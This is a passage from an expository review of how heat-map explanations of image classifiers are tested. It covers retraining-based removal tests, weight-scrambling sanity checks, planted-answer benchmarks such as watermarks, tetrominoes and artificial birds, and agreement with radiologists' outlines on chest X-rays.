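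Elisha and colleagues repeated their deletion experiments with blur, noise and other fillings instead of black, and the trends stayed the same. This suggests that the ranking of methods does not depend on the choice of filling, but every filling they tried still produces images of a kind the network was not trained on.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the remedy, in a procedure they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR computes a heat map for every training and test image and replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures the network's accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy means better heat maps. Two controls, a random ranking of the pixels and an edge filter, do not use the model.

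Hooker and colleagues tested several popular methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. SmoothGrad did no better. But squaring the values from the noisy copies before averaging them, or taking their variance, produced maps that far outperformed the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

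### What retraining costs and what it measures

ROAR requires a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each. This required training 120 networks, which was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. ROAR also returns one accuracy figure for a whole dataset, as Singh and colleagues point out, so a radiologist cannot use it to check whether the map for a particular image is faithful.

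A less obvious fault of retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Hooker and colleagues illustrated the advantage of retraining with artificial data in which four of 16 features were informative. They removed features in the order of a deliberately bad ranking, which put the other 12 first. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but held with retraining until all 12 were gone. However, the formula for the data shows that all 16 features share a source of noise, so the 12 were suppressors, which the original model could use to cancel noise in the informative features. The early drop without retraining reflected the original model's use of the suppressors, while the retrained models could cancel the noise using the four informative features alone.

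The same thing can happen with the chest film. Suppose the installed model relies on the hospital's marker, and faithful heat maps colour the marker on every film. When ROAR removes the marker and trains a new network, that network learns to use the cloudy patch instead. Accuracy barely changes, so the faithful maps get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed, and suggested testing many levels of removal to detect this.

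ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the highlighted area. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an early sign of this when smoothing a map improved its result until it was similar to Grad-CAM's. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined the effect systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred heat maps with a filter that had no access to the image or the network. The filter could not add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A different filter, which spreads the highest values to neighbouring pixels, improved the score in 74.

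Their comparison of two random maps shows why. They removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered pixels or as a single randomly placed rectangle. Retrained networks reached 71 percent accuracy with scattered pixels removed and 28 percent with the rectangle removed. Neither map contained any information about a model, but a solid block hides whole parts of a bird, while scattered gaps leave its shape visible. Grad-CAM's grid of large cells produces solid blocks, so part of its good performance on ROAR may come from its coarseness. Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD, a later variant that removes pixels differently to reduce such distortions. Blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

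More recent measures are designed to avoid unfamiliar images without full retraining. Singh and colleagues describe R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity, which remove only some of the highlighted or unhighlighted pixels at a time and can include a short round of further training so that the network adapts to missing pixels. IDSDS also includes further training. This takes less computation than ROAR, but it still alters the network, and a hospital wants to know about the version it has installed.

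### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input until no learned weights remained. After each step, they recomputed the heat map and compared it with the original. If the map stays the same throughout, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

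They also shuffled the labels of the training images at random, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Their medical example was a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that looks the same for both networks cannot reflect the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

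The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop's output by Grad-CAM's to get finer detail. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector. Fine detail in these maps, such as the stripes on a cat, is therefore weak evidence that the network used that detail.

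For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers displayed the map. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. When they kept the signs, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately. The formula includes each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image remains visible in the map regardless of what the network has learned, and a viewer who looks only at the outline would not notice that the network was broken.

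Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could have produced these failures. If a photograph contains a single centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, and two correct maps would look alike. They built tasks that ruled this out. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The Guided Backprop map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the map for a random network covered both halves. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed the test on these tasks. Their main evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to show that failing on ordinary photographs does not prove that a method ignores the model. They concluded that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods.

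A stronger criticism is that random noise can pass the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that a map of random noise gets close to the best possible score on a common measure of similarity, because independent patches of noise have no covariance. Gradients in deep networks somewhat resemble noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient passes.

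Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should stay partly the same after scrambling. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map will leave the lake uncoloured both before and after. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When they scrambled single layers in such a network, its outputs remained clearly correlated with the original ones. They did not dispute that explanations should depend on the model, but they rejected the idea that a larger change in the map means a better method. Several of them had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does poorly on the scrambling test, but their argument about the lower layers does not depend on that method.

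Researchers still use this test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to models that locate objects, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) apply it to their own new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* takes the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because random noise would also produce low similarity. The test gives a reason to investigate a method whose map does not change at all, but passing it is only a minimum requirement.

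In tests of stability, by contrast, the map should stay the same when the image changes slightly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that the result depends on how the network is trained. They trained a network on small pictures of clothing altered to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. This concentrated the gradient maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier under noise. But a measure of how much the map changes relative to the model's output worsened from 11.0 to 13.1, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90 to 80 percent. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps lowered the measure to 11.8. Stability cannot replace a test of faithfulness, because an edge detector, which does not use the model at all, is also stable under slight noise.

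### Different tests, different winners

Binder and colleagues became suspicious of the scrambling test because its results contradicted those of another test. In that test, they covered regions of an image with a blurred copy and checked how well each heat map predicted the fall in the model's score. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. The results of Binder, Adebayo, Hooker and their colleagues therefore support three different conclusions about the same three methods.

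| Method | Scrambling the weights | Covering regions | Removing and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Passes | Worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the display | Worse than Guided Backprop | No better than random |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | Best of the three | No better than random |

Even insertion and deletion, which use the same ranking of pixels, can disagree. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) tested explanations of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on photographs of Mexican buildings. Grad-CAM scored better on insertion, where higher is better, with 0.820 against 0.552 for AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers. AttnLRP scored better on deletion, where lower is better, with 0.315 against 0.414. AttnLRP's insertion scores varied widely,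 with a standard deviation of 0.445, so their average does little to predict its score on a particular image.

The scores also provide indirect evidence that the methods highlight different pixels on the same images. Two maps that rank the pixels in the same order must get the same deletion score, but for one network on ImageNet, Elisha and colleagues report average scores of 14.7 for Grad-CAM, 18.5 for Integrated Gradients and 20.3 for SHAP. A developer can therefore get different maps by running several methods on one film, and find a published test that supports whichever looks most convincing.

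### Scoring a map against a question

Some of this disagreement may arise because nobody has said which question the map should be used to answer. Someone who sees a photograph labelled "husky" may ask "why a husky?" or "why a husky and not another breed?". Fur might help distinguish a dog from a cat but not two breeds with similar fur. Elisha and colleagues sort questions by whether they involve a comparison, and by whether they concern a single class (huskies) or a group (dogs). They propose four scores to match these types of question.

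One of these scores is for questions that compare two classes. Let $A$ be the model's answer, $B$ the runner-up from the same group, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ the probabilities that the model gives them. The map should show what speaks for $B$ over $A$. A program removes the top share $\alpha$ of its pixels, which leaves the image $x_\alpha$, and computes the area under the curve of the gap between the two probabilities:

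$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha)-f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.60 for husky and 0.30 for another breed. One map highlights the ears, which resemble those of the other breed. Removing the ears changes the probabilities to 0.70 and 0.10, widening the gap from 0.30 to 0.60. Another map highlights the body. Removing the body instead changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.10, shrinking the gap to 0.10. The ears better answer the question about the two breeds, but an ordinary deletion test for "husky" would rank the body higher because removing it lowers the husky probability from 0.60 to 0.20.

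The remaining scores cover a class against the rest of its group, a whole group, and one group against another. The score for a whole group is the average fall in its members' probabilities. Elisha and colleagues applied all four scores to ten explanation methods, using four networks and three collections of photographs. Some methods ranked differently depending on the score. For the ImageNet network above, Integrated Gradients beat SHAP on deletion but lost on the comparison of two classes, scoring 13.5 to SHAP's 15.9, where higher is better. Elisha and colleagues had to adapt some methods for comparative questions, which may explain part of this reversal.

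IIA, a method that three of the four authors had helped to invent, performed best overall. They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the scores for groups were higher. But the scores measure different quantities, so a higher score does not show that the task was easier. They also did not ask users which questions they had in mind. Still, the idea fits radiology well, since a radiologist may already accept that the lung is abnormal and want to know why the model chose pneumonia over heart failure.

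### Faithful maps of unsound models

None of these tests can show whether the feature a model relies on is valid in the domain. The model that responds to the hospital's marker is an example. If its heat map colours the marker, blackening that corner in the first step might lower the pneumonia score from 0.91 to 0.30, which would give the map an excellent deletion score. The map will probably also change when a program scrambles the weights. ROAR does use the patients' true diagnoses, but when the test films come from the same hospital as the training films, the marker predicts those diagnoses as well.

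The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels are the extreme case. A network trained on chest films with random diagnoses could memorise nearly all of them, perhaps by a scratch or shadow peculiar to each film. A faithful map would highlight the scratch, and deleting the scratch would make the network's score for the diagnosis fall sharply, so the map would pass the test even though the diagnosis was random.

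## Experiments in which the right answer is planted

In a much-cited example, a heat map exposed a shortcut in a model that recognised horses in photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, explained the model's answers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward through a model's layers to divide its output among the inputs. On some horse pictures, most of the colour lay in the lower left corner, over a small watermark giving the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a watermark, but nobody had noticed this in the collection of 9,963 images.

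The researchers then cut the watermark out of horse pictures, and the model's evidence for "horse" became much weaker. When they pasted the watermark onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from car to horse. They also tested a deep neural network that was about as accurate. Its heat maps centred on the horse and rider, and removing the watermark hardly affected its answers. Models like the first are often called Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, the horse was reading its questioners' faces.

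Cutting and pasting the watermark proved that the model relied on it. The heat map helped by suggesting where to cut, but this one case can't show whether the map would have coloured the watermark even if the model had ignored it. The neural network is a partial control, because its maps for the same pictures looked different, but it differed from the first model in its whole design as well as in what it had learned. A stricter control would use one type of network and one set of pictures, and change only how well the watermark predicts the answer. Researchers can arrange this by building the data themselves, which gives them a planted ground truth: the correct explanation, known before anyone computes a heat map.

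### One watermark in three roles

In *Feature salience*, a preprint of February 2026, Clark and colleagues ran this controlled version of the horse case. They made three datasets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded dataset, a translucent watermark appears on 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures, so a network can use it as a shortcut. In the balanced dataset, the watermark appears on half of the pictures of each animal, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. The third dataset has no watermarks. For each dataset, they trained five networks on each of five random splits of the pictures.

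They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

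The confounded networks' performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, so they had learned to use it as a shortcut. If heat maps expose shortcuts, they should assign clearly more importance to the watermark in these networks than in the balanced ones.

To check this, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance $a$ of the $D_w$ pixels in the watermark $W$ by the average over all $D$ pixels of the picture:

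$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

The watermark covers 1,983 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, or 12 percent. The researchers divided its share of the total importance by its share of the pixels, so a value of 1 means that the watermark gets 12 percent of the importance, and a value of 2 means 24 percent. They calculated this value for each test picture with and without the watermark, using five attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (an approximation of SHAP based on gradients), Deconvolution (an early method that sends a signal backward through the network), and two versions of LRP. For comparison, they applied a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours.

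These are the average values for cat pictures with the watermark.

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

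Without the watermark, the same area of the same pictures scored close to 1. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variance in the measure, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained 2 or 3 percent. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance in the confounded networks. The difference was statistically significant but too small to help someone looking at a single map. For example, an auditor who saw a value of 1.8 from Integrated Gradients could not tell whether the network was confounded.

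When the comparison included the networks trained without watermarks, the training data explained more of the variance, between 8 and 31 percent. But the explanations assigned the watermark more importance for these networks than for any others, even though these networks could not have learned the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's importance depends mainly on its salience, meaning how much it stands out in the test picture. To separate brightness from sharp edges, they repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures contained the same information and the networks performed as well as before, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. So did Integrated Gradients, except in the networks trained without watermarks, probably because a bright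 watermark in inverted codes is close to the method's baseline of zero, where pixels get little attribution. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

A companion experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. The confounded version darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version fell from an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures. Every explanation method except Deconvolution assigned more importance to the lightness values of brighter pictures than to those of darker ones, whatever the network had learned about lightness.

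### How far the watermark result reaches

A high value does not by itself prove that a map is unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks performed worse on watermarked pictures, falling from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded set, so the watermark affected their output and a faithful map could colour it. The balanced networks performed equally well with and without watermarks, but they may have used some watermark pixels to remove the pattern from the animal underneath, which would make those pixels suppressors. The experiment does show that, for these networks, neither the presence nor the strength of colour on the watermark reveals a shortcut.

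The watermark result comes from a single classification task and a small convolutional network, and the attribution methods ran mostly on default settings. The five methods did not include Grad-CAM, which is widely used and had passed the scrambling tests. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat". That may matter, because Adebayo and colleagues had found that signed maps from Integrated Gradients depended much more on the network than absolute-value maps did. The measure would not detect a watermark that consistently counted toward "dog" in the confounded networks but in no consistent direction in the balanced ones.

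Lapuschkin and colleagues were still right about the horse model, since cutting and pasting the watermark showed that the model relied on it. To look beyond single pictures, they also used a program that sorts a model's heat maps into groups with similar patterns. For the horse model it found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the watermark in upright pictures, and the watermark in wide pictures. For the neural network, it singled out the artificial padding at the borders of aeroplane pictures, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Without such interventions, heat-map colour on a conspicuous watermark is weak evidence that a model relies on it.

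### Shapes hidden in noise

The watermark experiment is limited because nobody knows which pixels of the cats and dogs are informative. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) builds images in which every informative pixel is known. Each image mixes a T-shaped or L-shaped tetromino (a figure made of four squares) with a background unrelated to the answer.

In the simplest task, a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other. The correct explanation covers both places in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. A second version multiplies the shape and background instead of adding them, and a third moves and rotates the shape at random. In a fourth, every image has both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match.

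The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or an ordinary photograph. Smoothing makes nearby pixels similar, so a pixel just outside the shape carries information about the noise under the shape and can act as a suppressor. Clark and colleagues count any importance on such a pixel as an error. Because they score heat maps against the domain, a map can lose points for highlighting a pixel that the network uses.

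One of their measures is the share of total importance that falls on the correct pixels. If a map gives the shape 30 units of importance and the background 70, it scores 0.30. This measure does not penalise a map for showing only part of the shape, since the network may have used only that part. Another measure calculates how far the importance would have to be moved across the image to reach the shape, so near misses are penalised less than distant ones.

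The experiments tested sixteen attribution methods on three types of model, using only images the models had classified correctly. In most cases, scores were lower with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as the theory of suppressors predicts. No method was best in every case, and models with similar accuracy could produce very different maps. With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the methods on the tasks with moving shapes and paired shapes.

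The design probably helped the filter, because smoothing leaves few edges in the background and so the outline of the shape is the sharpest thing in the image. The researchers caution that the moving shapes were far more conspicuous than most objects of interest in real images. But an attribution method has access to the network as well as the image, so it is hard to defend one that locates the evidence less well than a filter that uses only the image.

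If correlated pixels cause the trouble, removing the correlations might fix it. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, using tetromino images of 8 by 8 pixels. Whitening replaces each pixel with a weighted mixture of pixels so that the new values are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They compared five whitening transformations, trained new models on the transformed images, and applied the same sixteen methods.

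Three of the transformations raised average scores for smoothed backgrounds nearly to the level for independent noise. These three treat all the pixels together and keep each new value matched to one original pixel. The other two helped less. One of them, Cholesky whitening, leaves the top left pixel unchanged and adjusts each later one for those before it, so its result depends on an arbitrary order. The improvement also varied considerably between attribution methods and types of model. The improvements support the view that correlations are a cause of the errors, but whitening is of limited use to a hospital that has already bought a model, because it has to be done before training.

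### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Oliveira and colleagues (2024) applied planted answers to medical images, using a benchmark of brain MRI scans with artificial lesions. The exact location of each lesion is known without a radiologist having to outline it. They mainly asked how first training a network on other images affects its explanations. Clark and colleagues cite the work as further evidence that attribution methods give importance to features outside the planted answer.

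Gjølbye and colleagues used the lesions and the tetrominoes to test PatternLocal, their method for reducing the importance assigned to suppressors. They report that it was consistently more reliable than established methods. They tuned every method's settings on separate validation images. This is fair to the competing methods, but if the tuning used the planted answers, a hospital could not repeat it on its own scans, which have none.

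Any method that favours bright or sharply outlined regions will assign importance to an artificial lesion that is brighter than the surrounding tissue, so a high score may be weak evidence about the network. The watermark experiment helps to explain this problem. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that match the brightness and contrast of their surroundings. This would be a harder test and, for many diseases, a more realistic one, although some real brain lesions do stand out.

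### Birds assembled from parts

The tetromino scores depend on what is informative in the data, even if the network reached the answer another way. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead estimates the correct explanation from the network's own behaviour. Its dataset contains 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, out of 2,592 possible combinations. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4 percent of the test birds correctly.

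Because a program draws the birds, it can draw the same bird without its beak. The fall in the network's score then shows how much the beak mattered. This is a deletion test, but it avoids the main problem with blacking out pixels, because the training images already included birds with missing parts. When a missing part meant that a bird could belong to several species, the researchers accepted all of those species as correct during training.

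A heat map is scored by adding up the importance inside each part and comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking by the actual effect of removing each part. The score is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\rho}{2}$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, so a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5 on average. If the true order of influence is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the heat map swaps only the beak and wings, the rank correlation is 0.9 and the score is 0.95. Other scores measure whether the map covers enough parts to identify the species, whether it highlights irrelevant parts, and whether maps for two species emphasise the parts belonging to each.

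Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method. All of them had trouble ranking the parts correctly, even when they found roughly the right areas. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. Grad-CAM and other coarse methods tended to miss relevant parts, possibly because the parts are small. The methods ranked differently on different networks, so a method that does well on one network may not do well on others.

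The drawings also allowed checks of explanations that are not heat maps. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answer by matching patches of the new image to stored prototypes, should match a beak with a beak. Of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same part as their prototype, and 26.3 percent touched no part of a bird. A counterfactual method was also tested, which swaps regions between two birds until the answer changes. For birds in the same pose that differed in about four parts, an average of 2.75 swaps per explanation joined regions with no part in common, such as an eye and a neck.

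Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the ground truth in this benchmark is itself an approximation. Removing one part at a time ignores how the parts act together, which is the same problem as covering only one of two cloudy lungs.

### A climate with a known formula

Climate scientists have a different reason to want correct heat maps, since they hope to learn something about the climate from them. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values are departures from the seasonal average, and their correlations copy those in real observations. From each map the researchers calculated a regional climate variable $Y$ by adding up a separate contribution from every grid point:

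$$Y = C_1(X_1)+C_2(X_2)+\dots+C_{458}(X_{458}), \qquad C_i(0)=0$$

Each function $C_i$ consists of straight pieces with different slopes, so warming and cooling can have unequal effects. The correct attribution for a grid point is $C_i(X_i)$, its contribution relative to average temperature.

A neural network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained 99 percent of the variance in $Y$ on the rest, compared with 65 percent for a linear model. Mamalakis and colleagues correlated the heat maps with the correct attributions over 100,000 test maps. The average correlation was about 0.8 for Integrated Gradients, occlusion of single grid points, the gradient multiplied by the input and one version of LRP. It was close to zero for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

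The gradient fails here because it measures how $Y$ would respond to a little extra warming, not how the present temperature has moved $Y$. Suppose two grid points both have the function $C(X)=2X$, and one is a degree warmer than average while the other is a degree cooler. Their contributions are 2 and −2, but the gradient is 2 at both. A scientist who reads a gradient map as a map of contributions would often get the direction wrong.

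The good results of the other methods need a similar qualification. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, applied to the formula itself with a baseline of zero, both give exactly $C_i(X_i)$, because the formula is a sum of separate functions. The benchmark therefore defines the right answer as these methods do, and their shortfall from 1 to 0.8 must come mostly from differences between the network and the formula. A network can predict $Y$ almost perfectly while dividing the credit differently among neighbouring grid points, whose temperatures rise and fall together. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that this rules out perfect agreement. Their linear model, which predicted worse, also had worse attributions, with an average correlation of about 0.55.

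The benchmark also exposed a fault in a popular version of LRP that could mislead a scientist. The method coloured the whole Atlantic as a positive influence in a case where the Atlantic's influence was negative. A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), extended the approach to convolutional networks. It used images of circles and squares in which each shape counts for one class and against the other, so it can test which methods get the direction of an influence right.

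### Are planted data too simple?

None of these datasets is as complicated as a chest X-ray. Tetrominoes have no anatomy, the birds have five parts, and the artificial climate has no interactions between regions. Hesse and colleagues concede that their images lack some of the challenges of real ones, but argue that the benchmark is useful as long as methods struggle to explain even the networks trained on it. On this view, a method that gives wrong answers where people can check them should not be trusted on harder images where they can't. Hesse and colleagues also tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts, which hardly changed the results because the networks learned to ignore them.

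The reply is sound if two conditions hold. First, the network must use the planted feature, because otherwise a map that leaves the feature blank may be correct. The fall in AUROC established this for the watermark, and high accuracy establishes it for the tetrominoes, where nothing else carries information about the answer. Second, the benchmark's definition of a correct explanation must fit the purpose of the map. Integrated Gradients did comparatively well on birds and ocean temperatures, where the right answer was a feature's effect on the output, but badly on the watermark, where the question was whether the feature had been informative in training. A developer who wants to know what the output depends on could reasonably keep using it, while an auditor looking for shortcuts should not rely on it alone. Clark and colleagues mention that a benchmark like theirs could lead people to reject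 a method that is fit for its purpose.

Success on planted data is weaker evidence than failure. A method may do well because the planted feature is conspicuous, because the formula suits it, or because someone tuned its settings on similar images. The same method could still fail on a faint nodule behind a rib.

Developers can reduce the gap by planting the answer in their own images. For the chest films, they could train one network on data in which the hospital's marker usually accompanies pneumonia, and another on data in which the marker is equally common in patients with and without pneumonia. If the heat maps colour the marker about as strongly for both networks, red over the marker in the installed model's heat maps is not evidence that the model relies on the marker.

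## Comparing heat maps with experts' annotations and gaze

Planted answers exist only for data that researchers build or alter. For ordinary medical images, researchers usually substitute a reference annotation, in which an expert marks the evidence for a finding. A program then measures how well the heat map matches the annotation. This tests plausibility, because the expert marks where the disease is visible and does not know which pixels the model used.

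Evaluators often treat a heat map's agreement with experts as if it also measured faithfulness. *Saliency-Bench*, a benchmark for visual explanations, describes evaluation as checking that a map highlights regions that influence the prediction, "aligning the model's rationale with human reasoning". But if a model relies on the hospital's marker, a faithful map would highlight the marker, which influences the prediction but doesn't match human reasoning.

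### Overlap and hit rate

A heat map has a value at every pixel, while an annotation is an outline. To compare them, a program first chooses a threshold and keeps only the part of the map above it. It then divides the area that the map $M$ and the annotation $R$ share by the area that they cover together, a measure called intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

Suppose the chest film is divided into small squares. The radiologist's outline of the cloudy patch contains 100 squares, the heat map covers 150, and 50 squares belong to both. Together they cover 200 squares, so the overlap score is 50/200, or 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match.

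The hit rate is more lenient. It is the share of films in which the heat map's highest-value pixel lies inside the outline.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) used both measures in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* and showed how far the two can diverge. On one film with fluid around the lung, the heat map had an overlap of only 0.078 with the reference outline, but its highest point fell inside the outline, so it counted as a hit. On another film, the outlines of a widened central chest region had an overlap of 0.682, but the point chosen as most representative fell outside the reference, so it counted as a miss.

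Overlap also depends heavily on the size of the finding. In this benchmark, Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid covered films about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels across. If a nodule of 50 by 50 pixels lies inside one cell and the highlighted region is exactly that cell, the overlap is 2,500/20,400, or 0.12. The map could hardly be better at that resolution, and it might be scored as a hit or a miss depending on where in the cell the peak falls.

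### The chest X-ray benchmark

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. They trained networks on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, to recognise ten findings, including an enlarged heart, collapsed or fluid-filled lung tissue, lung lesions, and support devices such as tubes. They used an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination of method and network design.

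Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on the test films. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark for interpreting the heat maps' scores. An overlap of 0.5 might be poor for a finding that radiologists outline almost identically, but excellent for one whose edges they disagree on.

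Grad-CAM applied to the DenseNet121 network design generally located findings best, so Saporta and colleagues compared this combination with the radiologists. The following figures come from their preprint, first posted in 2021.

| | Overlap | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall against the radiologists | 26.6% | 29.4% |
| Shortfall for lung lesions, the worst finding | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| Findings on which the maps were significantly worse | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
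| Findings on which the maps were significantly better | 2 of 10 | None |

The comparison favored the networks in one respect, because it included only films on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so that a wrong diagnosis would not count against the map. On the other hand, the radiologists knew which findings were present before they drew anything.

The maps could be poorly placed even when classification was accurate. The networks recognised support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the maps had an overlap of 0.163 with the devices and a hit rate of 0.357. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain part of this, since a tube is much narrower than one grid cell and the map's peak can land beside the tube. In general, the maps did worse on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. The preprint's abstract also listed findings that occur in several places on one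 film among those with the largest gap, but the published abstract names only small size and complex shape.

Maps also tended to agree better with the reference when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heat maps may therefore be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. But the correlation is weak, and it may partly reflect the difference between right and wrong answers, because the calculation included films the network had misclassified.

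Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a badly placed map may come from a sound model with a faulty attribution method, an unsound model with a faithful method, or faults in both. Any comparison with an expert has this ambiguity. They warn that a hospital might reject a good model because of a bad map, and conclude that heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual decisions.

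A good score is also ambiguous because, as Saporta and colleagues note, some findings, such as an enlarged heart, appear in much the same place on every frontal film. A program could score well on enlarged hearts by drawing the same blob over the middle of every chest, without using any model. A benchmark could detect this by scoring one fixed map for each finding as a control, much as the tests with planted answers used an edge detector.

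Grad-CAM, which generally did best against the radiologists' outlines, did badly in a later test based on the model's output. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes an experiment that kept only the part of each chest X-ray that a map ranked highest and recorded the model's prediction score as that part grew. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask (0.683). Integrated Gradients scored 0.711, and its variant Guided Integrated Gradients scored highest at 0.735. The networks and X-rays differed from those used by Saporta and colleagues, so the two rankings are not directly comparable.

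The same paper advises caution about the output-based score because its ranking conflicted with a companion score and with the researchers' visual impression that Grad-CAM's maps were more focused. The conflict between the scores is a good reason for doubt, but the visual impression is a weaker one because it concerns only plausibility.

### Maps of three-dimensional scans

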